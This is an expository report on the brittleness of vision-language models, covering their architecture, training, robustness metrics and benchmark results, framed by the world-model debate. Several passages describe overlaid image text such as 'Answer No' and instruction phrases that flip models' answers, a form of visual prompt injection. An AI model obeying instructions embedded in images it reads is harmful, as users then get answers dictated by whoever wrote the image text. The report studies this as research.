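# Brittleness of vision-language models under small input changes, and the case that it shows a missing world model

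## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images (or video) and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs and operate computers from screenshots. Their answers can depend on details of the input that should not matter. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) showed a picture to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model with about seven billion parameters, and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. They then applied a circular shift, moving the whole picture two pixels to the left and reattaching the columns that fell off the left edge at the right. The model answered no to the same question about the shifted picture.

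The two answers cannot both be right, because shifting a picture by two pixels does not change the number of butterflies in it. Other small shifts often changed the answer too. Rewording the question also changed it. When asked "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?", the model answered no.

### From pixels to an answer

Qwen2.5-VL has the three parts that *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists as typical of the field. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, also called a projector or a merger, converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model produces the answer. Alibaba's Qwen team gives the dimensions in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so readers can follow an image through the model step by step.

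The model first resizes the picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. A picture 896 pixels square needs no resizing, because 896 is 32 times 28. But the model would have to stretch or shrink a picture 1,000 pixels wide slightly, which blends neighbouring pixels before the network itself receives the picture. The model then cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, called patches. The 896-pixel picture gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all.

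The two-pixel shift moves the picture under a fixed grid of patches, so every patch loses two of its 14 columns of pixels and gains two from its neighbour. This hardly changes the numbers for a patch of plain sky, but it may change them a good deal for a patch that contains the edge of a wing. A person would struggle to tell the two pictures apart, yet almost every input to the encoder has changed at least a little. A network can still learn to give the same output for both versions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B does so most of the time.

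The encoder is a vision transformer with 32 layers that represents each patch as a vector of 1,280 numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of other patches' vectors, so the vector for a bit of orange wing also reflects what surrounds it. To save computation, 28 of the layers apply attention only within windows of at most eight by eight patches. The other four apply it across the whole image.

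The connector then joins the vectors of each group of four adjacent patches end to end, which gives 5,120 numbers. A small two-layer network turns these into a single vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vectors that the 7B version's language model uses to represent words. This reduces the 4,096 patches to 1,024 vectors, each representing a region of 28 by 28 pixels.

Other models compress more heavily. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, averages 16 patch vectors into one and then applies a single linear projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). For Qwen2.5-VL and its successor Qwen3-VL, *VTCBench* (2025) gives formulas from which the number of vectors follows. The same 896-pixel square then reaches the three language models in quite different amounts of detail:

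| Model | Side of a patch | Patches per vector | Region per vector | Vectors for the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14 pixels | 16 | 56 × 56 pixels | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 pixels | 4 | 28 × 28 pixels | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 pixels | 4 | 32 × 32 pixels | 784 |

The language model receives the question as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the image vectors take their place in the same sequence, like the embedding of any other token. The language model then processes image and text through the same attention layers, of which there are 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

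Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, describes an experiment by Zhi Zhang and others on what happens inside those layers. They blocked the flow of information between chosen positions in the sequence and measured how much performance fell. Blocking the path from the image tokens to the question tokens in the early layers lowered performance substantially. The early layers seem to copy visual information into the representation of the question, and the later layers seem to produce an answer from the combined information. Trott calls the work preliminary and doubts that anyone can yet say whether it holds for other models.

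At the end the language model assigns a score $z_t$ to every token $t$ in its vocabulary, which for Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 151,646 entries. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. A chatbot usually draws the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. For a longer answer, it adds each new token to the sequence and repeats the step. Rosenfeld and his co-authors turned off the random draw, so the model always took the most probable token. The same input therefore always gave the same output, so chance cannot explain the change from yes to no.

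Rosenfeld and colleagues plotted the probability of "yes" against the size of the shift in the picture and found large swings, too large for the changed answers to be explained as near ties. When "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, the answer changes at 0.5, so a model that gave "yes" 0.51 for the original picture and 0.49 for the shifted one would change its answer even though its estimate hardly moved.

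Some models depart from this scheme. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the open model of that name uses a tokenizer that converts a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 discrete codes, which share a vocabulary with the text tokens, and the tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct pixels, without captions. In Gemma 4 12B, the early and middle layers of the network itself behave as an implicit encoder, according to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026). *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture. Most of what researchers know about the inner workings of vision-language models concerns open ones, and Trott warns against applying it to closed models without testing them.

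### How the models learn

Training usually begins with matching pictures to captions. The best-known method is CLIP (2021), which *MS-Resampler* (2026) counts among the standard foundations for later models. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder side by side on batches of captioned pictures. For picture $i$ in a batch of $N$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

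where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the vector of picture $i$ and the vector of caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a number that controls how sharply the comparison separates good matches from poor ones. The quantity is small when the picture lies much closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures. SigLIP, the family from which Gemma 3 takes its encoder, replaces this competition within the batch with a sigmoid loss, *Firebolt-VL* (2026) explains. The sigmoid version treats each pairing of a picture and a caption as a separate yes-or-no decision.

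Next-word prediction does most of the remaining work. The developers feed the model text interleaved with images, and training raises the probability of each token that actually came next. For Qwen2.5-VL the Qwen team started from an encoder with CLIP-style training and from a finished language model, then trained in three phases:

- on 1.5 trillion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition, with only the encoder changing;
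- on 2 trillion tokens of more varied material, including questions about images, with every part of the model changing;
- on 0.6 trillion tokens with longer sequences, such as long videos and documents.

Each example counts separately in these objectives. Naming the butterflies correctly in one picture improves the model's score on that example, but no term in the formulas compares its answers to two versions of the same picture.

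Instruction tuning comes last and turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. The Qwen team used about 2 million examples of instructions with good responses, half of them text only, then applied preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, they kept the encoder frozen during both steps. Instruction tuning could therefore change how the language model used the visual vectors, but not which vectors the encoder produced for a given picture.

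The order of these steps varies. For Qwen3-VL, the same team first trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens and then unfroze the other parts, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Besides the usual vectors, that model also adds features from three different depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) kept both the encoder and the language model frozen. They trained a connector of only 50 million parameters to join the encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, language models that cannot handle images natively. So a language model can answer questions about pictures without any change to its own weights, which is relevant to the question of where its knowledge of the world comes from.

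### What the benchmarks ask

The butterfly question is an example of visual question answering, which means answering a natural-language question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its modern form and collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 photographs and clip-art scenes. They told the question writers to stump an imagined smart robot with questions that any human could answer from the picture. The questions range from "How many slices of pizza are there?" to whether a person in a photograph has 20/20 vision.

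Ten other people answered each question. A model's answer scores

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

so an answer that three of the ten gave earns full marks and one that two gave earns two thirds. Exact matching of this kind is workable because people answer such questions briefly: 89% of the answers were a single word. Agrawal and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question, some of which came from people who had answered without seeing the picture.

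Later benchmarks are more specialised. DocVQA asks about scanned documents, TextVQA about writing in photographs, and SeedBench about things such as counting, location and spatial relations. NaturalBench pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so that a model cannot do well by ignoring the picture. Rosenfeld and his co-authors used all four, partly because the questions call for a yes or no, a letter, or a short phrase, which makes it easy to check whether two answers are the same. An ordinary accuracy score is based only on the answer to the original image, so a model gets the same credit whether or not a two-pixel shift would change its answer.

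### World models and the disputed claim

In this report, a world model is an internal representation of things, their relations and how they change, which a system uses to answer or act. When a person looks at a cup on a table through a camera and steps to the left, the cup shifts in the frame and a different patch of wall appears behind it, but the person knows the cup hasn't moved. If someone tips the table, the person expects the cup to slide off. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*).

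*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a world model into two stages, perception and prediction. In perception, a system uses what it senses to represent the current state, including objects that have gone out of sight, which crows, dolphins and chimpanzees can all track. In prediction, it works out what that state will become, either on its own or after an action. Researchers disagree about what else should be part of the definition, such as whether the representation must be explicit or complete.

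The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that large language models never build stable internal models of the world, and that this causes many of their strange errors. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he extends the argument to systems that interpret video. Applied to vision-language models, the argument is that answers that flip after a trivial change, or stay the same when the scene has really changed, are evidence that the system has no internal model of the scene. Other researchers accept that these errors happen but attribute them to shortcuts learned in training, weak perception, or a failure to use knowledge the model has.

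## Kinds of small change, and how failures are scored

A model fails when its answer changes but should not, or stays the same but should change. To count these failures, a researcher must first decide how each change to the input affects the correct answer. This is easy when a picture of butterflies is shifted by two pixels, and harder when a picture is rotated by 30 degrees.

### Four kinds of perturbation

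A perturbation is a small change made to an input to see whether the output changes. A meaning-preserving change leaves the correct answer the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each picture, for example by shifting it up to 16 pixels sideways, adding or trimming up to 16 pixels on every side, or shrinking it to 90% of its size. They also had a language model write ten rewordings of each question and translate it into 11 languages. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, made even smaller changes to the text of search queries by changing the case, introducing typing errors or altering the punctuation. They then compared the pictures that CLIP-type models retrieved before and after.

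A corruption degrades the image in a way that cameras, weather or file compression might. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) used 49 types of alteration, most of them corruptions such as noise, fog and blur. It applied 42 types at three strengths and the other seven in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. A corruption usually doesn't change the correct answer but removes some of the evidence for it, and a strong enough blur removes all of that evidence. How bad the image looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much accuracy drops. Averaged over nine models, a mild frosted-glass filter lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 8.1 percentage points, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6.

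An adversarial change is one that somebody has computed in order to cause an error. The search for it usually stays within a limit,

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and the left-hand side measures the size of the difference between them. With $p = \infty$, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A successful search proves that an error exists somewhere within the limit. It gives no estimate of how often a user would run into one, so success rates for adversarial attacks and flip rates for ordinary shifts are not comparable.

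A meaning-changing edit is a small change to the image or question that changes the correct answer, such as painting out one of the two butterflies or changing "two" to "three" in the question. The original picture and its edited version, each shown with the same question, form a minimal pair. *PARC* (2025) makes this distinction for both images and questions, treating rewordings separately from changes to either input that alter the expected answer.

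### Two opposite faults

These changes expose two faults, which *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes as too much sensitivity to meaningless changes and too little sensitivity to meaningful ones. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, defines an adversarial example for each. Here $x'$ is the changed version of input $x$, $f$ gives the model's answer, and $o$ gives the correct one. In the first kind, the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not ($f(x') \ne f(x)$ and $o(x') = o(x)$). In the second, the model's answer stays the same although the correct answer changes ($f(x') = f(x)$ and $o(x') \ne o(x)$).

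| | Model's answer stays the same | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stays the same** | Stable, whether right or wrong | Oversensitive |
| **Correct answer changes** | Insensitive | Responsive, though the new answer may also be wrong |

A model that answered "yes" to every question would never change its answer when the image was shifted or the question reworded, but it would also be wrong whenever an edit changed the correct answer to "no". Stability alone is therefore no sign of understanding, and a study that uses only meaning-preserving changes cannot distinguish such a model from a good one.

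Training a model to ignore small changes can make it miss changes that matter. Suppose developers train a classifier to give the same answer to every image within distance $\epsilon$ of a training image. If a few strokes within that distance turn one handwritten digit into another, the classifier learns to ignore those strokes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that the more robust a classifier was to ordinary adversarial noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the more often it disagreed with people about digits altered in this way. This happens because a small change in pixels can be a large change in meaning. The experiment used digit classifiers, so it doesn't establish that a vision-language model trained to tolerate shifts would start to miss edits, but it is a reason to measure both kinds of failure.

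### Cases where the definitions are hard to apply

A rotation can preserve meaning for one question about a picture and change it for another. The answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" is the same at any angle, but the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the lamp?" depends on the layout. Turning the picture by 180 degrees always reverses the left-right order of the two objects. Turning it by 30 degrees reverses the order only if the line between them was within 30 degrees of vertical, and then only in one of the two directions.

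Rosenfeld and his co-authors had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the NaturalBench questions by whether they depend on orientation, then rotated the images in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, as they should, but many answers to the other questions changed too. Only the changes in this second group are clear evidence of oversensitivity, to the extent that Claude sorted the questions correctly.

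Mirror images raise the same problem. Saxena and colleagues include horizontal and vertical flips among their 49 alterations and compare every answer with the correct answer for the original image. On a question about which object is on the left, a model that reads the mirrored image correctly loses a point. A model that reads inverted colours correctly also loses a point on questions about colour. Part of the accuracy drop they report for such changes may therefore come from answers that are correct for the altered image.

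How much a crop removes depends on the size of the picture. Trimming 16 pixels from each side removes about 3% of the width of a 1,024-pixel picture and 10% of the width of a 320-pixel one. Rosenfeld and his co-authors judged that their crops almost never removed anything needed for the answer. If a crop cuts off one of three spectators, the correct count falls to two, so the crop is a meaning-changing edit. If it cuts off the only clock, "What time is it?" can no longer be answered from the picture, and a model that repeats its earlier reply is guessing.

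Printed text is the hardest change to score. Rosenfeld and his co-authors wrote phrases such as *Answer "No"* in red near the centre of the picture. Most questions aren't about this text, so their correct answers stay the same. But when a question is about writing in the image, the added text may be part of the correct answer. On SeedBench, it affected 58% of the images in that category, compared with 12% to 18% in the others.

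A changed answer could also mean that the overlaid text covered something important, or that the model followed it as an instruction. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, separated these explanations by placing an instruction, a random string and an empty box in the same position. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the instruction flipped 19.2% of answers, the random string 6.4% and the box 4.3%. They conclude that the language model reads the overlay as a command. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has represented the scene, because it concerns whose instructions the model follows.

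The circular shift has a smaller flaw. The columns moved to the opposite edge create a seam and may put a sliver of someone's arm on the wrong side. This can hardly change a count when the shift is two pixels, but it might when the shift is 16 pixels and the picture is small. Padding makes no seam, and on NaturalBench padding and cropping affected 17% of images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same share as the shift, so the seam is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift's effect. But padding changes the size of the picture, which may change how the model resizes it. Rosenfeld and his co-authors dealt with this for scaling by adding a version in which they shrank the picture and then filled the border to restore the original size.

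Rewordings need the same scrutiny, because they can change the correct answer. "Are there two butterflies?" and "Are there exactly two butterflies?" have the same answer for a picture of two butterflies, but arguably different answers for a picture of three.

### Scores for changes that should not matter

Take $N$ original inputs $x_i$, each with $n$ altered versions $x_{ij}$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is the share of all altered inputs on which the answer differs from the answer to the original:

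$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij}) \ne f(x_i)]$$

The share of images affected counts an image once, however many of its versions flip:

$$\text{share affected} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij}) \ne f(x_i)\ \text{for at least one } j]$$

If a test uses 10 images with 20 altered versions of each, and the model's answer flips on 14 of the 200 altered inputs, the flip rate is 7%. The share of images affected could be 10%, if all 14 flips come from one image, or 100%, if four images have two flips each and the other six have one each.

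| Where the 14 flips occur | Flip rate | Share of images affected | Mean answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one image | 7% | 10% | 0.09 bits |
| On all ten images | 7% | 100% | 0.35 bits |

The share of images with at least one flipped answer also rises with the number of versions tried. If each version had an independent 7% chance of flipping the answer, the expected share would be $1 - 0.93^n$ for $n$ versions, or 30% with five versions and 77% with 20. In the NaturalBench test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flipped on about 7% of altered inputs. With 27 versions per image, independent flips would have affected 86% of images. The actual share was 36%, so flips cluster in some images while most have none.

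Names for these scores vary between papers. Wani and colleagues call the two quantities "instance flip rate" and "image vulnerability". Saxena and his co-authors count only answers that go from right to wrong in their "flip rate". *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports "answer flip" figures of 9.6% for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 under slight changes of exposure. These appear to be shares of images affected in 15 tries, so they probably shouldn't be compared directly with a 7% flip rate.

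Many studies report only the drop in accuracy, which hides flips that cancel out. When Wani and his co-authors shifted pictures sideways, 694 answers flipped one way between right and wrong, and 618 flipped the other way. In total 1,312 answers flipped, but the number of correct answers changed by only 76. The same drop also means more on some benchmarks than on others, because models can answer some questions without the image. Saxena and his co-authors therefore measured accuracy with the image removed. Including the image added 46.7 points on MMBench, which depends mostly on perception, and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning and specialist knowledge. A 10-point drop would wipe out about a fifth of that gain on MMBench and more than four fifths on MMMU-Pro.

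Answer entropy measures how widely the answers to one item are spread:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of versions, original included, that receive answer $a$. It is zero when all the answers agree, and Rosenfeld and his co-authors call an item stable in that case. An image with 7 "yes" and 14 "no" answers has an entropy of 0.92 bits. But entropy takes no account of which answer belongs to the original. If one of the 20 versions flips, the answers split 20 to 1 and the entropy is 0.28 bits. If all 20 versions flip to the same new answer, they split 1 to 20 and the entropy is again 0.28.

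The margin shows how close a model came to answering differently. Wani and his co-authors define it as the gap in log-probability between the best answer $a^*$ and the runner-up:

$$m(x) = \log P(a^* \mid x) - \max_{a \ne a^*}\log P(a \mid x)$$

The margin is the difference between the log probabilities of two answers. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a margin of 0.04, and 0.90 and 0.10 give 2.2. If the margin shrinks after a shift, the shift affected the model even if its answer stayed the same.

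Confidence on the original picture seems to predict stability better for short answers than for long ones. For answers of a word or a letter, Rosenfeld and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and stability under changes to the image. Jung and colleagues studied models that reason at length before answering, and found that the margin on the original picture barely predicted stability. The small margins appeared later in those answers, at single words. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text for two nearly identical pictures until it chose "a" for the first and "another" for the second, and it ended with different predictions about a robot's next action.

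Models that produce similarity scores or rankings instead of answers need other measures. Tran and Rossetto define "instability" as the divergence between the lists of search results before and after an edit. They use "brittleness" more narrowly than this report does, to mean instability relative to how far the edit moved the query's vector. Adding a full stop therefore scores very high on brittleness if it hardly moves the vector but reorders the results.

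### Scores for changes that should matter

For $M$ minimal pairs, paired accuracy is the share in which the model answers both members correctly:

$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f(x_k) = o(x_k)\ \text{and}\ f(x'_k) = o(x'_k)]$$

*NaturalBench* (2024) calls this "question accuracy". For its stricter "group accuracy", a model answers the same two questions about each of two images and gets a point only if all four answers are right.

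On a pair with two possible answers, random guessing gets both members right $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 25\%$ of the time. For group accuracy, the chance level is $(\tfrac12)^4$, or about 6%. If a model ignores the image and answers "yes" with probability $q$, it gets both members of a pair right with probability $q(1-q)$, because one needs "yes" and the other "no". This is never more than 25%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0% on pairs and 50% on single questions. A paired accuracy well below 25% therefore suggests that the model is repeating its answer, whereas a score of 25% would suggest guessing.

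Accuracy on single items only loosely determines the paired score. A model that gets 80% of single items right could get both items right in as few as 60% of pairs, if each error falls in a different pair, or as many as 80%, if the errors fall two to a pair.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does the equivalent for models that rate how well a caption fits an image, and scores the two faults separately. One score is the average change in the rating when the caption is paraphrased. Another is how often the model rates the true caption above one with a wrong object, colour or number, where guessing would score 50%.

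### Telling sensitivity from measurement error

Some models change their answers even when the input stays the same. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly on 43 home videos at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. Depending on the configuration, 16% to 37% of the videos changed label between runs. The researchers attribute this to the provider's serving software, and note that such models also sample a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer. The sample is small, and many cases in this yes-or-no diagnosis lie close to the boundary, so answers to easy questions would probably vary less.

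Randomness inflates the share of images affected more than it inflates the flip rate. If a model changed 5% of its answers at random, testing 20 altered versions per image would make $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of images appear affected even if the alterations had no effect. To correct for this, researchers can send the unaltered input as many times as there are altered versions, compute the same scores, and count only the excess over that baseline as sensitivity.

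The baseline has to come from the same model under the same settings. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 answers from language models (5.4%) differed between two runs. The number of differing answers per model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a configuration change between the runs accounts for some of the differences.

Researchers can more easily tell whether an altered image caused a flip when the model is open. Jung and his co-authors repeated one complete setting on open models, with random sampling turned off and one input processed at a time, and all 1,040 outputs were identical. A flip under those conditions must come from the altered image. Outside researchers don't have that control over GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the flips in those models could be run-to-run variation.

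A significance test helps only if it tests the right thing. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025) applies McNemar's test to answers before and after a change to the question. With $b$ answers going from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. If 30 answers get worse and 10 get better, the statistic is 10, good evidence that accuracy fell. If 20 get worse and 20 get better it is zero, although just as many answers changed. The test detects a net loss of accuracy and can miss brittleness altogether.

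An answer can be scored as changed when only its format differs. "Two", "2" and "2." are the same answer, but a program that compares strings would count them as three. Rosenfeld and his co-authors removed differences of case, spacing and final full stops. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" can still be counted as different answers, even when answers are short. Wani and his co-authors computed the probability of each listed option and took the highest, instead of having the model generate text. This removes both formatting differences and random choice, but it tests something slightly different from the written answer a user would receive.

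When a model flips its answer to an ambiguous question, the fault is mostly in the question. If half a person is visible at the edge of a photograph, "Is there one person in the picture?" has two defensible answers, and people would disagree about it too. Researchers can show several people both the original and the altered version and drop the items on which they disagree. This also tests whether a change meant to preserve the meaning did so.

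Wrong labels can distort accuracy and paired accuracy, but not the flip rate, which compares a model's answers before and after a change. One wrong label makes a correct pair of answers count as a failure, so if 5% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would score only about 90% on pairs.

Label errors can have a large effect on scores where models already do well. POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, took its labels from an older image collection. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected them, and the ranking of models shifted notably. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a model needs to look at an image more closely. Under the old labels, 234 of the method's quick answers counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those were right, 41 were on questions that *RePOPE* had removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

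## Changes that should leave the answer alone

In a November 2025 study, Rosenfeld and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University measured how common the butterfly error is. They tested five open models on NaturalBench, which has 7,600 samples. They also tested one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three more benchmarks, using about 14,000 questions from SeedBench and 5,000 each from DocVQA and TextVQA. Finally, they tested two closed models, GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the first 560 images of NaturalBench.

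### Shifted pictures and reworded questions

The 27 altered versions of each image were eight sideways shifts, the smallest of them four pixels, eight crops or paddings, three ways of shrinking the picture, two rotations of 30 degrees, and six pieces of overlaid text. These are the results on NaturalBench:

| Model | Flip rate, all changes | Images affected, all changes | Images affected by shifts | Images affected by rotations |
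|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 32% | 14% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% | 14% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 93% | 19% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 49% | 17% | 16% |

Most of GPT-4o's 93% comes from overlaid text, which changed its answer on 92% of images, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, two of the six phrases changed GPT-4o's answer to a given image. The phrases included *Answer "Maybe"* and an instruction to the model to reply that it didn't know, either of which would change almost any normal answer if followed. The flip rates for the other 21 changes work out at about 8% for GPT-4o and 7% for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So the two closed models were no steadier under shifts, crops and small rotations than Qwen, an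 open model with seven billion parameters.

Some of the closed models' changed answers could be run-to-run variation. But if each shift had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, eight shifts would change it at least once on 49% of images. The actual share was 19%, so the changes are concentrated on the same images. Random variation could still contribute on images where two answers are nearly tied.

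LLaVA-1.5-7B looks the most stable, but its lower flip rate may partly reflect an easier test. The model shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift of a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of about five pixels in the network's input.

The share of images affected varied little between benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 37% on DocVQA, 34% on SeedBench and 38% on TextVQA. The type of question mattered more. On SeedBench, sideways shifts affected 31% of images for both counting questions and questions about written text, but only 14% to 16% for questions about the overall scene, object identity, interactions or visual reasoning. Counting people or reading a sign depends on small details that a model can often do without when telling a kitchen from a street. Rotation also did more harm to text, affecting 26% of images on DocVQA compared with 14% on SeedBench.

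Rewording a question had about as much effect as altering its picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer to a third of the NaturalBench questions under at least one rewording, and to 39% under at least one translation. A few of these machine-written versions may have changed the question's meaning.

Rewording a query also changes which images a model retrieves. Tran and Rossetto ran 190 search queries against about a million video frames. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results more than typing errors or punctuation did. The model most robust to paraphrases used a full language model as its text encoder instead of CLIP's, which suggests that part of the problem is how CLIP learns language.

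### Which answers flip

Flips cluster in some images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more accurate on questions whose answers didn't flip. It answered 79% of the original NaturalBench questions correctly, compared with 88% of those whose answers stayed the same under every change to the image. On the 43% whose answers also stayed the same under every rewording and translation, it got 91% right.

These figures imply a much lower score on the fragile questions. Rosenfeld and his co-authors classed 71% of questions as stable under changes to the image in this analysis, so if $a$ is the accuracy on the remaining 29%,

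$$0.71 \times 0.88 + 0.29\,a = 0.787$$

and $a$ is about 0.56. The 71% is somewhat higher than the 64% that the main results imply, so the estimate is rough. But each question has two possible answers, and a coin toss would get 50% right. Many of the flips therefore happened on questions that the model could barely answer in the first place. A flip on such a question shows that the model doesn't know the answer, which is a less surprising failure than losing an answer it had firmly grasped. Such flips need not be near ties, though, as the butterfly example showed.

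Questions whose answers varied with the image tended to be those whose answers varied with the wording. Low confidence also accounts for most of this link. When Rosenfeld and colleagues controlled for the model's confidence, about 28% of the association remained.

Different models are unstable on some of the same questions, though the overlap is modest. The correlation between two models' patterns of stability ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 and was highest for the two Qwen models. This was enough to make small open models useful for checking a closed one. A simple classifier used their stability to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right, and it identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with 92% precision. Using Gemini's own confidence identified 21% at the same precision. Accepting every answer would give 82% precision, which is Gemini's overall accuracy.

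In February 2026, Wani and colleagues found much the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. They drew four separate sets of 3,500 images from SeedBench and applied a similar range of changes. At least one change flipped the answer on 37.6% of images. Across all the changes, 2,821 answers went from right to wrong and 2,690 from wrong to right.

Wrong answers changed more often than correct ones, which the near-balance between losses and gains hides. With sideways shifts, the model lost 694 correct answers and gained 618 across about 28,000 altered inputs. The overall flip rate of 6.2% implies roughly 420 more flips from one wrong option to another. Since the model answered most of the original questions correctly, these counts mean that about 4% of correct answers changed, compared with about 10% of wrong ones.

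To check whether the alterations could have changed the correct answers, Wani and his co-authors tested 100 images from another benchmark, GQA, using changes that can't move an object. Gaussian blur flipped 8.0% of answers, moderate JPEG compression 7.4% and random noise 2.9%, while changes in brightness or contrast flipped at most 1.8%. Changed spatial relations can't explain these flips, but blur does remove some detail, and the sample is small.

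### Damaged images

In March 2026, Saxena and colleagues tested their 133 corruption settings on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Their main comparison covered nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

Most mild corruptions did little harm. On MMBench, the models scored 85% to 91% with clean images. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the 42 mild settings lowered the score by at most one percentage point. One point is about nine questions in a test of this size, so many of these losses could be due to chance.

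A few settings did great damage, and every model lost between 26 and 34 points on MMBench under its worst one. The most harmful were strong versions of "upsample", which resamples the picture, and "elastic transform", which warps it. Averaged over the nine models, strong upsampling removed about 66% of the accuracy gained from having the image, and the strong elastic transform removed 54%. These pictures are visibly degraded, so the losses are less surprising than an answer that flips after a two-pixel shift.

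The frosted-glass filter is harder to explain because it did more harm at its mildest setting than at its strongest on both benchmarks. A developer who tested only the strongest setting and found a small drop would wrongly conclude that milder settings were safe.

Some one-step changes also lowered accuracy on MMBench. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1, mirroring the picture by 6.9 and removing the colour by 3.2. Part of this may be because the changes altered the correct answers to some questions. On MMMU-Pro, inverting the colours lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

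On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B got 31.5% right with clean images and about 24% with no image at all, so the images added only about 7.5 points that corruption could remove. Averaged over all the settings, its accuracy was slightly higher with corrupted images than with clean ones. The smaller drops on MMMU-Pro therefore don't mean that the models processed its images better.

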